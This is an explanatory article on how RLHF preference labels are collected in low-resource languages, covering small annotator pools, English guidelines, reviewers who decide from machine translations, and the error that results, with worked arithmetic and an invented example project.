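# Collecting human feedback in low-resource languages with few annotators and English guidelines

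## How human feedback is collected in a small language

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it late in training a chat assistant, once the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. A person reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better, and this record is called a preference label. Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes this as one of the core intuitions behind RLHF.

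The label is relative, so if both responses contain errors, the annotator (a person paid or volunteering to make such judgements) still picks the less bad one, and a model can still learn from the choice. In many projects, annotators also rate how strong their preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", although developers often reduce this to A or B before training.

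In the standard method, developers first use the labels to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses people preferred tend to score higher. The developers then tune the assistant towards responses that score well. Because the reward model scores far more responses than any annotator reads, a bias in a thousand labels can affect every conversation the assistant has in that language.

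### The people and companies involved

The developer, the company training the assistant, decides what to ask and whom. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) groups these choices into four kinds: selecting annotators, writing their instructions, checking their work, and combining their judgements when several people judge the same item. Existing pipelines differ greatly in these choices.

Developers often buy human feedback from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. Before work starts, the developer and vendor agree on guidelines, the written rules and examples that annotators use to judge responses. A small contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration, when it inspects the early batches, rejects a larger share of them than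 it will later, and refines what it wants.

There may be more than one company between the developer and the annotator. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies active in collecting and labelling data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some of these firms employ their workers, and others run platforms that pay contractors by the task. An annotator who finds a guideline unclear may be separated from the person who wrote it by several contracts.

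Annotators read each item and vote on it. When they disagree or are unsure, the vendor can escalate the item to a reviewer with authority to decide it. On an English project, that reviewer reads the same text as the annotators, but on a project in another language, an English-speaking reviewer may decide from English text alone.

The need for calibration may explain why developers write the rules in English and let someone who reads English settle the hard cases. Calibration depends on someone at the developer being able to read an early batch and see what is wrong with it. Nearly everyone on the team can do this in English, but there may be no one who can do it in Hausa or Tamasheq. This explanation is inferred from how the contracts work, as vendors have not explained the arrangement themselves.

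### Few annotators, several votes

A low-resource language has little digital text and few trained annotators, however many people speak it. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers and still usually counts as one. The field has no universally accepted definition, so *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024), a survey with 81 responses from researchers and practitioners who work on such languages, let respondents decide what counted. Most researchers would include Tamasheq, a Tuareg language of the Sahara, but might disagree about Malaysian.

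In a small language, the shortage of people matters as much as the shortage of text. Respondents to the survey said that fluent speakers are hard or impossible to find on the usual annotation platforms, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Marivate (2026) writes in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that judging open-ended model answers takes deep linguistic and cultural competence, while literacy might have been enough for simpler tasks. By his count, fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any benchmark for language technology.

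Readers need to know both the size of the annotator pool (how many different people judge items in one language on one project) and the votes per item (how many of them judge the same item), but descriptions of annotation projects tend to give only one of these numbers. *PolyGuard* (2025), a project to build a multilingual safety-moderation tool, collected three votes per item in each of 16 languages when it checked its data with people. In total, 191 different people took part, or about 12 per language if nobody worked in more than one. The votes per item alone would not have shown this, because the same three people could have judged every item in a language.

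### An invented project

The following project is invented, and its round figures keep the arithmetic easy:

- 1,000 response pairs, all in one low-resource language
- a pool of four annotators, native speakers who also read English
- three votes per pair
- guidelines in English only
- one English-speaking reviewer, who sees a machine translation of each pair on which the annotators split

Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs make 3,000 votes, or 750 for each of the four annotators, so one person's habits affect the votes on three quarters of the pairs. If the vendor had found 60 annotators and kept three votes per pair, each annotator would cast 50 votes, and one person's habits would affect one pair in twenty.

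For example, an annotator might compare two responses to a user who asked for a message to an older neighbour whose goats keep getting into the vegetable garden. Response A states the problem in its first line and asks the neighbour to mend the fence. Response B opens with greetings and questions about the family, then mentions the goats and lets the neighbour propose a remedy. Most speakers of this language would send B because they would hear A as a rebuke.

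The vendor's software assigns the pair to three of the four annotators. The first possible source of problems is the pool of annotators itself. Because the vendor needed people who read English, all four may well be young graduates from the capital. The votes would then reflect only their sense of how to address an older neighbour in a village, and having the fourth annotator vote too would not add a different perspective.

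The guidelines also leave room for annotators' own judgment. One rule, written with the chatty preambles of English-language assistants in mind, tells annotators to prefer responses that are direct and free of filler. Two of the annotators decide that greetings are not filler and vote for response B, which includes one. The third applies the rule as written and votes for A. None of them seems careless, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question.

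Under the project's rules, a unanimous vote becomes the label and a split vote goes to the reviewer. This escalation is the third point at which the process can distort the feedback. The reviewer reads a machine translation that has turned the greetings into a row of stock sentences: "I hope you are well," "I hope your children are well," "I hope the work is going well." These look like filler, which the guidelines prohibit, so the reviewer picks A. The dataset then records A as the better response, and the final label doesn't show that two of the three native speakers chose B.

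Preferring A is the source-language reading of this pair. A source-language reading is the meaning an item takes on when someone judges it through the language of the guidelines, here English, instead of through its speakers' usage. Translation can produce this reading, but the annotator who voted for A is a native speaker who read the original text and reached the same answer by following the guidelines faithfully.

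### Random and systematic error

Suppose each of the three annotators loses concentration on one vote in ten and picks the wrong response, without favouring either blunt or polite messages. If the majority decided every pair, a label would be wrong only when at least two annotators slipped on the same pair, which would happen on about 28 pairs in 1,000. These errors are random, so over many labels they average out and don't push the reward model consistently towards bluntness or politeness. They still cost money, because a noisier dataset has to be larger to train the model equally well.

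Now suppose instead that the right choice in 100 of the pairs depends on a greeting, and that every annotator follows the rule against filler and votes for the blunt response. The majority is wrong on all 100. Fifty votes per pair would not change that, and another thousand pairs labeled under the same rule would contain the same mistake. This is systematic error, meaning mistakes that lean in one direction and remain however many labels the developer collects. It is also hard to detect from the labels alone, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with one another. An agreement score, which measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, would be high on those pairs.

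Escalation can turn random errors into systematic ones. If each annotator slips on one pair in ten, the three votes split on 270 of the 1,000 pairs, and the invented project sends all of those to the same English-speaking reviewer. If that reviewer prefers blunt responses, more slips by the annotators mean more labels exposed to that bias. A developer who worried only about careless annotators might add such a reviewer as a safeguard and end up with a worse dataset than a simple majority vote would have given.

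Some evidence suggests that inconsistent annotators' errors tend to lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority judgement of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors with no consistent direction would mostly have left the averages unchanged. The study concerns judgements of harm and does not single out low-resource languages, so it gives no figure for a project like the invented one, but it does show that assuming errors will cancel out is a poor default.

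### What is publicly known

No public source found so far documents a preference-labelling project at one vendor that combines a handful of annotators, English guidelines and an English-speaking reviewer. That these occur together is an inference from separate evidence for each, which varies in quality and often comes from related kinds of work.

Little is published about how human feedback is collected, for ordinary commercial reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the collection of preference data one of the "most opaque pieces of the pipeline" and reports that, as of 2026, no open model is known to have been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they have bought.

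Some datasets are exceptions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) names its vendors and reports three to five votes per sample, though its 13 languages are all widely used. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger effort at Meta, covering 47 language varieties. The team wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers from the relevant regions translated them and filled in local details. At least three annotators judged each pair of responses. The team also trained one or two expert annotators per language. Where an expert had judged a response, that judgement served as the label for testing automatic judges, so someone who reads the language had the final say even though the prompts began in English. The 47 varieties are also mostly widely used languages and their variants, for which experts are easier to find.

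Academic projects can also have native speakers settle disagreements between annotators. For *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), two native speakers annotated the samples in each language and a third resolved their differences. If the two annotations could not be reconciled, the researchers discarded and replaced the sample. This method requires at least three qualified people per language and the freedom to discard samples. A vendor with four annotators and a deadline may not be able to spare the people or discard samples.

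Developers' own accounts usually do not fully explain how feedback is collected in a small language. *Introducing IndQA* (OpenAI, 2025) presents a test of knowledge about Indian culture, for which 261 experts wrote and reviewed questions in 12 languages. The experts revised one another's work until sign-off, and each prompt comes with an English translation "for auditability", so someone who reads no Odia or Telugu can inspect the items. OpenAI does not state who decides if the experts cannot agree. The experts also produced questions for evaluating models rather than preference labels.

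The clearest evidence of English-speaking reviewers deciding on text in other languages comes from content moderation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, by Lien and Vishwanath, analyses a leaked document that describes Facebook machine-translating borderline posts for these reviewers. Other moderators have had no usable translation. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20*, retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker whom TikTok's Kenya hub assigned videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. He relied on whatever signals he could understand, and a reviewer with a poor translation and a clear English rule is in the same position. But moderators judge whether a post may stay online,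 and their habits may not carry over to comparing two answers from an assistant.

Vendors' project rules have mostly become public by accident. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports Business Insider's finding that Scale AI, a large vendor, kept client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The 85 documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, with guidance for contractors on the weaknesses of its chatbot Bard. They confirm that detailed manuals exist and that vendors keep them secret. The published description of them does not specify which language the manuals used for work outside English, or who made the final decision on disputed items. The testimony that Arends gathered from Kenyan data workers in 2026, which covers monitoring, pay and sudden redundancy, does not answer these questions either.

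## Recruiting the annotators and deciding how many are enough

The invented project had only four annotators for its language. Pools this small occur because few speakers have done annotation before and few companies pay for it. Requiring annotators to read English then excludes many of the remaining candidates.

### Why few people are available

Engineers can extend a model to more languages faster than anyone can find people qualified to judge its output, a shortage Marivate calls the annotation scarcity paradox. By his account, annotation teams for low-resource languages were small between 2014 and 2018 and sometimes had only one annotator per language. Benchmarks multiplied over the next four years, and critics within the field complained that a small pool of multilingual academics was doing much of the annotation. A vendor that starts collecting feedback in such a language today is probably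 recruiting from the same small pool.

When platforms such as Prolific have too few speakers, researchers fall back on people they know. This solves the immediate problem, but it tends to supply people who resemble the recruiter, often from the same city or university. Respondents to the survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues complained of a lack of funding in both industry and universities, which they often attributed to the idea that some languages carry less prestige than others.

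A language can have many speakers and still have little demand for annotators. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners who build language tools or detect harmful content in four languages, including Swahili, with about 100 million speakers, and Tamil, with about 80 million. Participants said companies had always underfunded annotation for less profitable regions. One recalled that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. A Quechua linguist who wanted companies to build text collections with Quechua speakers said Google had proposed voluntary work.

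This testimony concerns moderation and research datasets, not preference labels, but some of the same vendors do both kinds of work. Sama, a vendor in Nairobi, moderated content for Meta until January 2023. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports that, according to the company's website, moderation made up only 4% of its business and data annotation the rest. Such a firm may well recruit both kinds of worker in similar ways, although that is an inference.

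### Reading English as a hiring requirement

*Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) is the clearest example of English being used as a hiring filter. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and English checked how software had analysed sentences from Wikipedia articles about wars. They saw each sentence in their own language, but the extracted subject, verb and object were in English, as were the answer labels, so the researchers hired only people proficient in English. One of the seven questions required English because it asked how well the English verb kept the meaning of the original. Others, such as how the writer seemed to view the subject, did not, and the researchers could have written those in the annotators' own languages.

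A vendor whose guidelines exist only in English has a similar reason to hire only people who read English. The language can also influence where a vendor opens offices. Elswah lists a clear English accent and young workers who would accept low wages among the things that drew technology companies to Kenya.

Requiring English also changes who is in the pool. Where people learn English mainly at school, the requirement selects those who stayed in school longest, like the young graduates in the invented project. A market trader who doesn't know English could not apply, although she writes to her older neighbours every week and may know better than the graduates whether a message without greetings sounds rude. Research teams also end up with similar people because they have little money. Shahid and colleagues report that these teams often relied on undergraduates, and Kiswahili researchers told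 Elswah that they had used students or friends.

An annotator's background can change the label. A Tamil researcher interviewed by Shahid and colleagues gave the example of "you are my sweetheart". The researcher said that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate the comment harmless, while women who had received such comments recognised it as part of a wider pattern of harassment. This is one person's account, and it concerns gender and experience rather than schooling. None of these works compares the judgements of speakers who read English with those of speakers who don't, so the size of the distortion in a preference dataset is unknown.

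### One language, several dialects

A vendor can hire enough native speakers and still have nobody who understands part of the material. Elswah interviewed 23 moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates in Kenya and Tanzania. She found that vendors in Nairobi had hired almost only Kenyans to moderate Kiswahili from the whole region, although Tanzania has more speakers. The word *shoga*, for example, can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "homosexual" in Kenya.

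Kenyan moderators who were unsure about a Tanzanian post used their own judgement or asked someone nearby. One former moderator said the quality analyst, who was also Kenyan, would tell them to make a decision and raise it later in training. If the decision was wrong, their score still went down. The vendors could probably have hired Tanzanians, since a Kenyan digital rights advocate told Elswah that bringing workers from other African countries into Kenya is comparatively easy. Another former moderator thought the companies had assumed that "Swahili is just Swahili".

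Matching each item to the right annotator is hard. An industry practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that their company had given Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects they did not understand. The company often failed to match content with suitable moderators because language-identification software performs poorly on low-resource languages.

This mismatch would cause systematic error in preference labelling. Suppose a Tanzanian user asks for a message to a friend, and one response uses *shoga* as a friendly form of address. Four Kenyan annotators might all reject that response, in perfect agreement, and adding a fifth Kenyan annotator would not correct the error.

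### How many annotators published projects use

Papers often report how many people judged each language. Five papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, though they are not a representative sample and none collected preference labels to train an assistant.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) had one native speaker per language rate machine translations for meaning and for fit with their purpose and audience. *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) relied mostly on one author per language to build CALQUE, a test of whether models prefer natural phrasing to literal translations from English. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had two native speakers per language mark the phrases with which assistants corrected or affirmed a mistaken user. *Beyond Factual QA* (Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) asked three people per language to rate questions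 and answers meant to offer mentor-like guidance.

| Work | Languages | Annotators per language | Items judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merx and colleagues | French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer, Javanese | 1 | 160 translations per language |
| Nakai and colleagues | English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese | Mostly 1, with a second for a subset | 5,583 sentence pairs in all; the second annotator judged 50 per language, or 100 in Japanese |
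| *Pushback in a Haystack* | English, German, Chinese, Hindi, Yoruba | 2 | 200 lines per language |
| Bhalerao and colleagues | English, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian | 3 | 60 question-and-answer pairs per language |
| Xia and Gomez-Zara | English, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | 3, reduced to 2 in Japanese | 50 sentence analyses per language |

Annotator counts are low even though most of these languages have plenty of text and many speakers online. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that their own native languages limited which languages they could cover. Bhalerao and colleagues say a larger annotation effort was not feasible because the task needed native speakers who also knew the subject.

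If each language has only one annotator, differences between languages can't be distinguished from differences between annotators. Merx and colleagues found that a language model's ratings of how well translations suited their purpose had a correlation of 0.82 with their annotator's ratings in French, but only 0.54 in Khmer. The model may be worse at Khmer, or the one Khmer annotator may have used the scale in an unusual way. Only adding more Khmer annotators could show which.

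Two annotators' opinions are not fully independent if both start from the same judgement. For *Pushback in a Haystack*, the lead annotator first labelled English machine translations of the non-English responses. Native speakers then reviewed those labels against the original text and added, removed or changed them. This helped the team apply its categories consistently, and the speakers sometimes disagreed with the English labels. But any label that neither speaker challenged would appear in both sets.

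A small pool also makes it hard to distinguish a careless annotator from one with a different view. Xia and Gomez-Zara counted how often each annotator's answer differed from both other annotators' answers, and kept those whose rate was within one standard deviation of the average for their language. One Japanese annotator failed this test despite passing the introductory quiz and an attention check.

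However, among any three numbers, the one furthest from the average is at least one standard deviation from it. The rule can therefore exclude a person whose answers differed only slightly more often than the others' did. If two annotators come from the capital and one from a distant province, the rule may remove the only person who speaks the provincial dialect.

### Why more items cannot replace more people

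Suppose a vendor wants to know what share of an assistant's messages speakers find too blunt. Annotators differ in strictness, so one might object to half of the messages and another to a third, and each would object at about the same rate in a new batch. Assume these personal rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around the average for all speakers. I chose 10 to make the arithmetic easy, and it does not come from a study.

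The vendor's estimate can then go wrong in two ways. It may have hired unusually strict or lenient people, and individual votes also vary from item to item. The standard error, which is the typical size of the resulting mistake, combines the two:

standard error = √( a²/k + v²/(k × n) )

Here *k* is the number of annotators and *n* is the number of votes each one casts. *a* is the spread between annotators, which is 10 points, and *v* is the variation in single votes, which is at most 50 points for a yes-or-no judgement.

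More votes per person make *n* larger, which shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on the number of people alone. Three annotators therefore leave a standard error of at least 10/√3, or 5.8 points, however many items they judge. Thirty annotators bring that minimum down to 1.8 points. With *v* at its maximum of 50, the totals are:

| Annotators | Votes each | Total votes | Standard error |
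|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2.0 points |

Collecting ten times as many votes from the same three people barely improves the estimate. Thirty people who cast a total of 300 votes give a better estimate than three people who cast a total of 3,000.

Which three people a vendor finds is partly luck, so across many projects these errors would go in different directions. Within one project, the same three people judge everything, so their average bias is present in every batch and is systematic error for the model trained on their labels.

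Asking annotators to compare two responses removes some of the variation between annotators. Someone who is harsh about everything is equally harsh about both responses, so the harshness does not affect the choice, but a preference for short answers or formal address still does. The same formula then applies to the share of pairs in which each annotator picks, for example, the more direct response.

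If a hiring rule, such as requiring annotators to read English, biases the sample, hiring more people under that rule will not remove the bias. Suppose speakers who read English object to blunt messages 8 percentage points less often than speakers in general. An estimate from thirty of them would typically fall within about 2 points of a figure that is 8 points too low.

### The effective number of annotators

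So far, the arithmetic assumes that everyone casts the same number of votes. If one person does most of the work, that person's habits dominate and the size of the pool is misleading. The effective number of annotators corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Each *p* is one annotator's share of the votes. If all annotators judge the same amount, the effective number equals the actual number. If three annotators cast 60%, 25% and 15% of the votes, the squared shares add up to 0.445 and the effective number is 2.2. With the same 10-point spread between annotators, the minimum standard error rises from 5.8 points with equal shares to 6.7.

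The problem can be harder to see in a larger pool. If one person in a pool of ten casts half the votes and the other nine divide the rest equally, the effective number of annotators is only 3.6. PolyGuard averaged about 12 people per language, but the effective number would be 12 only if they shared the work evenly. A vendor could report this figure without identifying anyone, because calculating it requires only a vote count for each anonymous annotator.

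The formula also treats annotators' leanings as independent, which is unlikely when they come from one university or one group of friends. Suppose the correlation between any two annotators' leanings is 0.5. With *k* annotators who share the work equally, the effective number becomes *k* / (1 + 0.5 × (*k* − 1)). Four people then count as 1.6, and adding more from the same group can never bring the figure above 2. Recruiting one person from elsewhere may therefore help more than recruiting several more from the same group.

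### Ways to widen the pool

A vendor can recruit by region as well as by language. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian online platform with about three million users a day, hires moderators from each Kiswahili-speaking country to review that country's posts. Elswah describes this as uncommon and costly, and questions whether much larger platforms could copy it. A preference project with 1,000 response pairs is far smaller, and a few people from each region could finish it in a few days.

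Speakers who live abroad may be easier for an American or European company to find, and many read English, so hiring them tilts the pool further toward English readers. They may also have lost touch with current usage. Sheng, for example, a variety of Kiswahili associated with young people in Nairobi, constantly takes in new words from songs, memes and politics. To ensure quality, Xia and Gomez-Zara accepted only residents of Japan for their Japanese task and only residents of China for their Chinese one. Emigrants are a safer choice for checking facts or standard grammar than for judging slang or manners.

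Language learners could also help where native speakers are scarce. With a dictionary or a machine translation, they might manage tasks that depend mainly on meaning, but they would probably find tone harder to judge. Merx and colleagues describe a Khmer translation that their annotator scored 100 out of 100 for meaning but 50 for suitability, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". The two scores differed by more than 20 points on 12% of all items and on 21.4% of conversational ones. A learner might see that the meaning was right but miss the harshness. Learners who rely on a machine translation are also likely to judge the English version of the item, a problem that native speakers should help to avoid.

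Community organisations can reach people that job advertisements miss. Local researchers told Shahid and colleagues that they involved linguists, activists and affected communities when writing their annotation guidelines. Keeping such partners involved is difficult without money. A researcher working on Quechua said people were willing to volunteer but could not do so indefinitely. The team annotated only part of its data, and even that took months.

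Volunteers can also lose out. In a survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues, more than two thirds of respondents said they had at least once not received proper credit for their work, such as payment or authorship. Ousidhoum and colleagues warn that appeals to community and personal ties can turn into emotional manipulation. A vendor working for a commercial developer has little excuse for relying on free labour.

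Paying more people for a short time doesn't have to cost much. Xia and Gomez-Zara paid 12 annotators $40 each for about 70 minutes of work, or $480 in total. Thirty people at that rate would cost $1,200, which is small compared with a $500,000 contract. Finding and preparing them is probably the larger expense. Xia and Gomez-Zara's annotators each had to read an introduction with ten examples and pass a five-question quiz before they started.

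A developer can also collect the same number of votes by having more people judge fewer items. But a reward model needs to learn from varied prompts and responses, and 100 pairs cover much less than 1,000, however well people judge them.

A compromise would keep the regular annotators and have a larger group judge a small sample of pairs. In the invented project, 20 extra people could judge 30 pairs each. Their 600 votes would add a fifth to the 3,000 already planned, and the formula gives a standard error of about 3 points for the group's average lean. If the four regular annotators chose the direct response much more often than these 20 did on the same pairs, the developer would know that the regular pool leaned toward directness.

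The extra group would be most useful if it included people who do not read English, with instructions in their own language. Otherwise, all 24 people would be English readers, and their agreement would be little evidence of what other speakers think.

### When a few experts are better

A developer might reasonably prefer three excellent annotators to 30 average ones. If experts' leanings have a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 10 for ordinary annotators, differences between people leave a standard error of 2.3 points with three experts, and it would take about 19 ordinary annotators to match that.

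This works best when nearly all competent speakers would agree on the answer. Any fluent English speaker can tell that "I play the cello" is right and "I play of the cello" is wrong. Nakai and colleagues kept only pairs for which their annotator preferred the natural sentence, so one careful native speaker could do most of the annotation. Experts are also a good choice for medical and legal questions, because a larger number of untrained people may repeat a common mistake.

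The argument is weaker for matters on which ordinary speakers differ. If some speakers find a message rude and others do not, the developer needs to learn about that disagreement too. Experts may disagree less because they know more, or because they went to the same schools and learned the same standard variety. Three linguists from one department could agree closely about how to address an older neighbour and all be wrong about how people in a village do it. Respondents to the survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues complained that projects rely on standardised varieties because established researchers and well-funded institutions have more power.

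Expertise can also come from experience. The Tamil researcher who gave the "sweetheart" example worked with feminist activists and survivors of harassment as well as specialists in gender studies. A vendor that required experts to have a degree and good English would have missed some of the people who understood those comments best.

Developers could use experts to judge grammar and factual accuracy and a wider group to judge tone and politeness. Someone would first have to sort the items, and that person would need to know the language well enough to recognise, for example, that several greetings in a row are a matter of politeness.

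## Writing the guidelines in English or in the annotators' language

An English rule can change a vote even when the annotator reads both responses in their own language. In the invented project, one annotator understood every word of the rule, took "free of filler" to cover greetings, and voted for the blunt message.

### Misreading the rule

Guidelines are full of definitions and exceptions, and annotators who pass an English requirement still differ in how easily they read them. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, timed 124 people who worked from English instructions. Each person saw a task and the answer a chatbot should give, then wrote the missing part of the prompt in English. Native English speakers averaged 2.07 minutes per example, and the others averaged 3.27, or 58% longer.

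Preference labelling wouldn't necessarily take 58% longer. The participants were writing English, which probably slows people down more than reading it does, and the timings don't separate reading from writing. Most participants rated their English at C1 or C2, the top two levels of the European scale, so weaker readers might be slower still. The gap also varied between the ten sets of examples. Non-native speakers took more than two and a half times as long on one set but were slightly faster on another.

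The slower workers' annotations were not clearly worse. The researchers rejected annotations that gave away the answer, broke the required format or showed that the person had misunderstood the task. On average, 83% of the annotations by people whose only native language was English passed, compared with 82% for native Chinese speakers and 80% for native Dutch speakers.

One rejected annotation came from someone who misread the task. The annotator was supposed to write three possible reasons why a sentence made no sense, so that a model could pick the right one, but instead asked the model to grade the sentence A if it was unreasonable and B if it was not. Reusens and colleagues do not give this person's native language, so the mistake may have nothing to do with reading English as a foreign language. The researchers could spot the mistake because the annotator had written text. A preference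 label records only a choice between two responses, so it would not reveal that the annotator had misread the guidelines.

Paying annotators a fixed price per item could make misreading more common. Someone who takes 58% longer per item earns 37% less per hour, and could catch up by no longer rereading the guidelines. The participants in this study were paid by the hour, so they didn't have this reason to hurry.

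### Terms with no equivalent, or with several

Translating the guidelines spares annotators from reading English, but some terms do not translate well. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test that government AI institutes, led by Singapore, ran in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models. Human annotators and a third model then judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

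The Telugu translator found that many terms had no clear equivalent and that Telugu speakers often write the English word in Telugu script. In Malay, a prompt that asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to *menyalin* ("copy") it, which sounds far more innocent, and the change affected the response. The same mistranslation in guidelines could turn a rule against forging documents into a rule against copying them.

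The guidelines may also cover only one of a word's several uses in the annotators' language. The best-documented case is the Arabic word *shaheed*, which Meta's moderation rules treated as equivalent to "martyr". Meta therefore considered the word praise and removed posts that used it for anyone on its list of dangerous people. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in a 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, that people also use the word in neutral news reports and for victims of accidents or disasters. According to the Board, Meta removed more content for this word than for any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board advised Meta to drop the blanket rule and look for signs of violence in the post, such as a picture of a weapon.

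Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and is not a low-resource language. Many of those speakers could have told Meta that its translation was too narrow. Hiring more Arabic-speaking moderators would not have solved the problem if they all had to apply the same rule. In a language with four annotators, a mistake like this could last longer because fewer people could notice it. The case comes from moderation, though, and no comparable account exists for preference labels.

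### Examples that show English manners

Annotators learn a rule partly from its examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 English datasets for testing language understanding. The people who wrote the test questions had often copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, an effect the researchers call instruction bias. The effect could be weaker when annotators choose between two responses instead of writing questions.

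For the joint test, the guide defined a refusal with the example "sorry I cannot help with that", which is how an English-language assistant typically refuses. Farsi responses often gave an explanation first and refused later, or only suggested a legal alternative. The Farsi annotator thought this might be because a flat refusal can seem impolite. The model judge detected Farsi refusals only when they came at the start of the response.

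In the Japanese results, the judge's errors on refusals were systematic. It missed many refusals but never reported one where the human annotators saw none. Among 400 responses from one model, the annotators counted 152 refusals and the judge found 67 of them. For the other model, it found 150 of 224.

The English example may not be the cause. In Kiswahili, the judge missed a refusal that began with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"), which is almost a translation of the example. Human annotators also recognised many indirect refusals using the same definition. The risk is probably greater for annotators who are told to apply the rules literally, or who lose pay when a reviewer overrules them.

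Local guidelines shouldn't permit all indirectness either. One prompt in the joint test was about denying girls an education. The English response condemned the idea, while the Farsi response said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The Farsi response was acceptable under the guidelines, but the annotator worried that it could reinforce sexist beliefs. Farsi guidelines would need to explain how clearly an assistant should disagree, with examples written by Farsi speakers.

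### Reasons that annotators must write in English

Some projects ask annotators to explain their votes, and HelpSteer3-Preference collected its explanations in English. In the invented project, the annotator who chose the blunt message could quote the rule about filler, while the two who chose the other message would have to explain, in a second language, why a complaint about goats should include asking after a neighbour's children. A reviewer comparing the written reasons might find the quotation more convincing.

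The way people write in a second language may add to this advantage. When Reusens and colleagues asked people to paraphrase English sentences, native speakers often rewrote them freely, while non-native speakers mostly kept the structure and replaced words with synonyms. Annotators who write this way may find it easier to defend a vote when the guidelines already state the reason for it. No study found so far measures whether annotators change their votes to avoid a difficult explanation.

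The joint test's spreadsheets also made it easier to agree with the judge than to disagree. In the Kiswahili sheet, the judge's verdict and its reasons, written in English, appeared beside the space for the human verdict. Annotators had to comment only if they disagreed with the judge. The Japanese team recommended hiding the judge's verdicts in future tests.

The Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines closely even when they seemed wrong. One response explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and added a warning against misuse. The annotator considered it questionable but marked it acceptable, as the guidelines required. Another response contained no harmful steps, yet the annotator had to reject it because it had no warning. These objections are public because Vij and colleagues let each team describe its difficulties. From the labels alone, the annotator would appear to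 have agreed with both decisions.

### Starting from English labels

In *Pushback in a Haystack*, native speakers revised a lead annotator's English labels instead of starting from scratch. The labels covered four kinds of phrase: explicit refutation of the user's claim, indirect pushback, praise and confirmation.

Both German annotators refused to count certain adjectives as praise, including *bildhafte* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical"). They also overruled the lead annotator on a line that called an association "surprising". The published examples include two Chinese lines on which both annotators overruled the lead annotator. These cases were uncommon, but a project that used only the English translations would have missed them.

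People who start from someone else's answer can anchor on it, meaning they adjust it too little. The agreement scores are consistent with this. The two English annotators, who had trained together at length and then worked independently, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators who started from English labels reached 0.80 in German, 0.87 in Hindi, 0.88 in Chinese and 0.89 in Yoruba. For phrases that confirmed the user's claim, the English pair scored 0.71 and the Yoruba pair 0.87.

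Yoruba speakers are unlikely to have found an English scheme easier to apply than the people who developed it in English did, so the shared starting labels probably account for part of the Yoruba pair's agreement.

A more favourable explanation is that the suggested labels could have made both annotators more accurate. Most disagreements during practice arose because one annotator had missed a phrase that they later accepted as valid, and suggested labels draw attention to such phrases. If another Yoruba speaker labelled some of the lines without suggested labels and marked much the same phrases, anchoring would be a smaller concern.

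When both Hindi or both Yoruba annotators disagreed with an English label, the lead annotator had made a mistake, such as missing a phrase. Differences in meaning between the languages came up mainly in German and Chinese. It is unclear whether the English categories fit Hindi and Yoruba well or whether the annotators felt free to correct oversights but not to question the categories.

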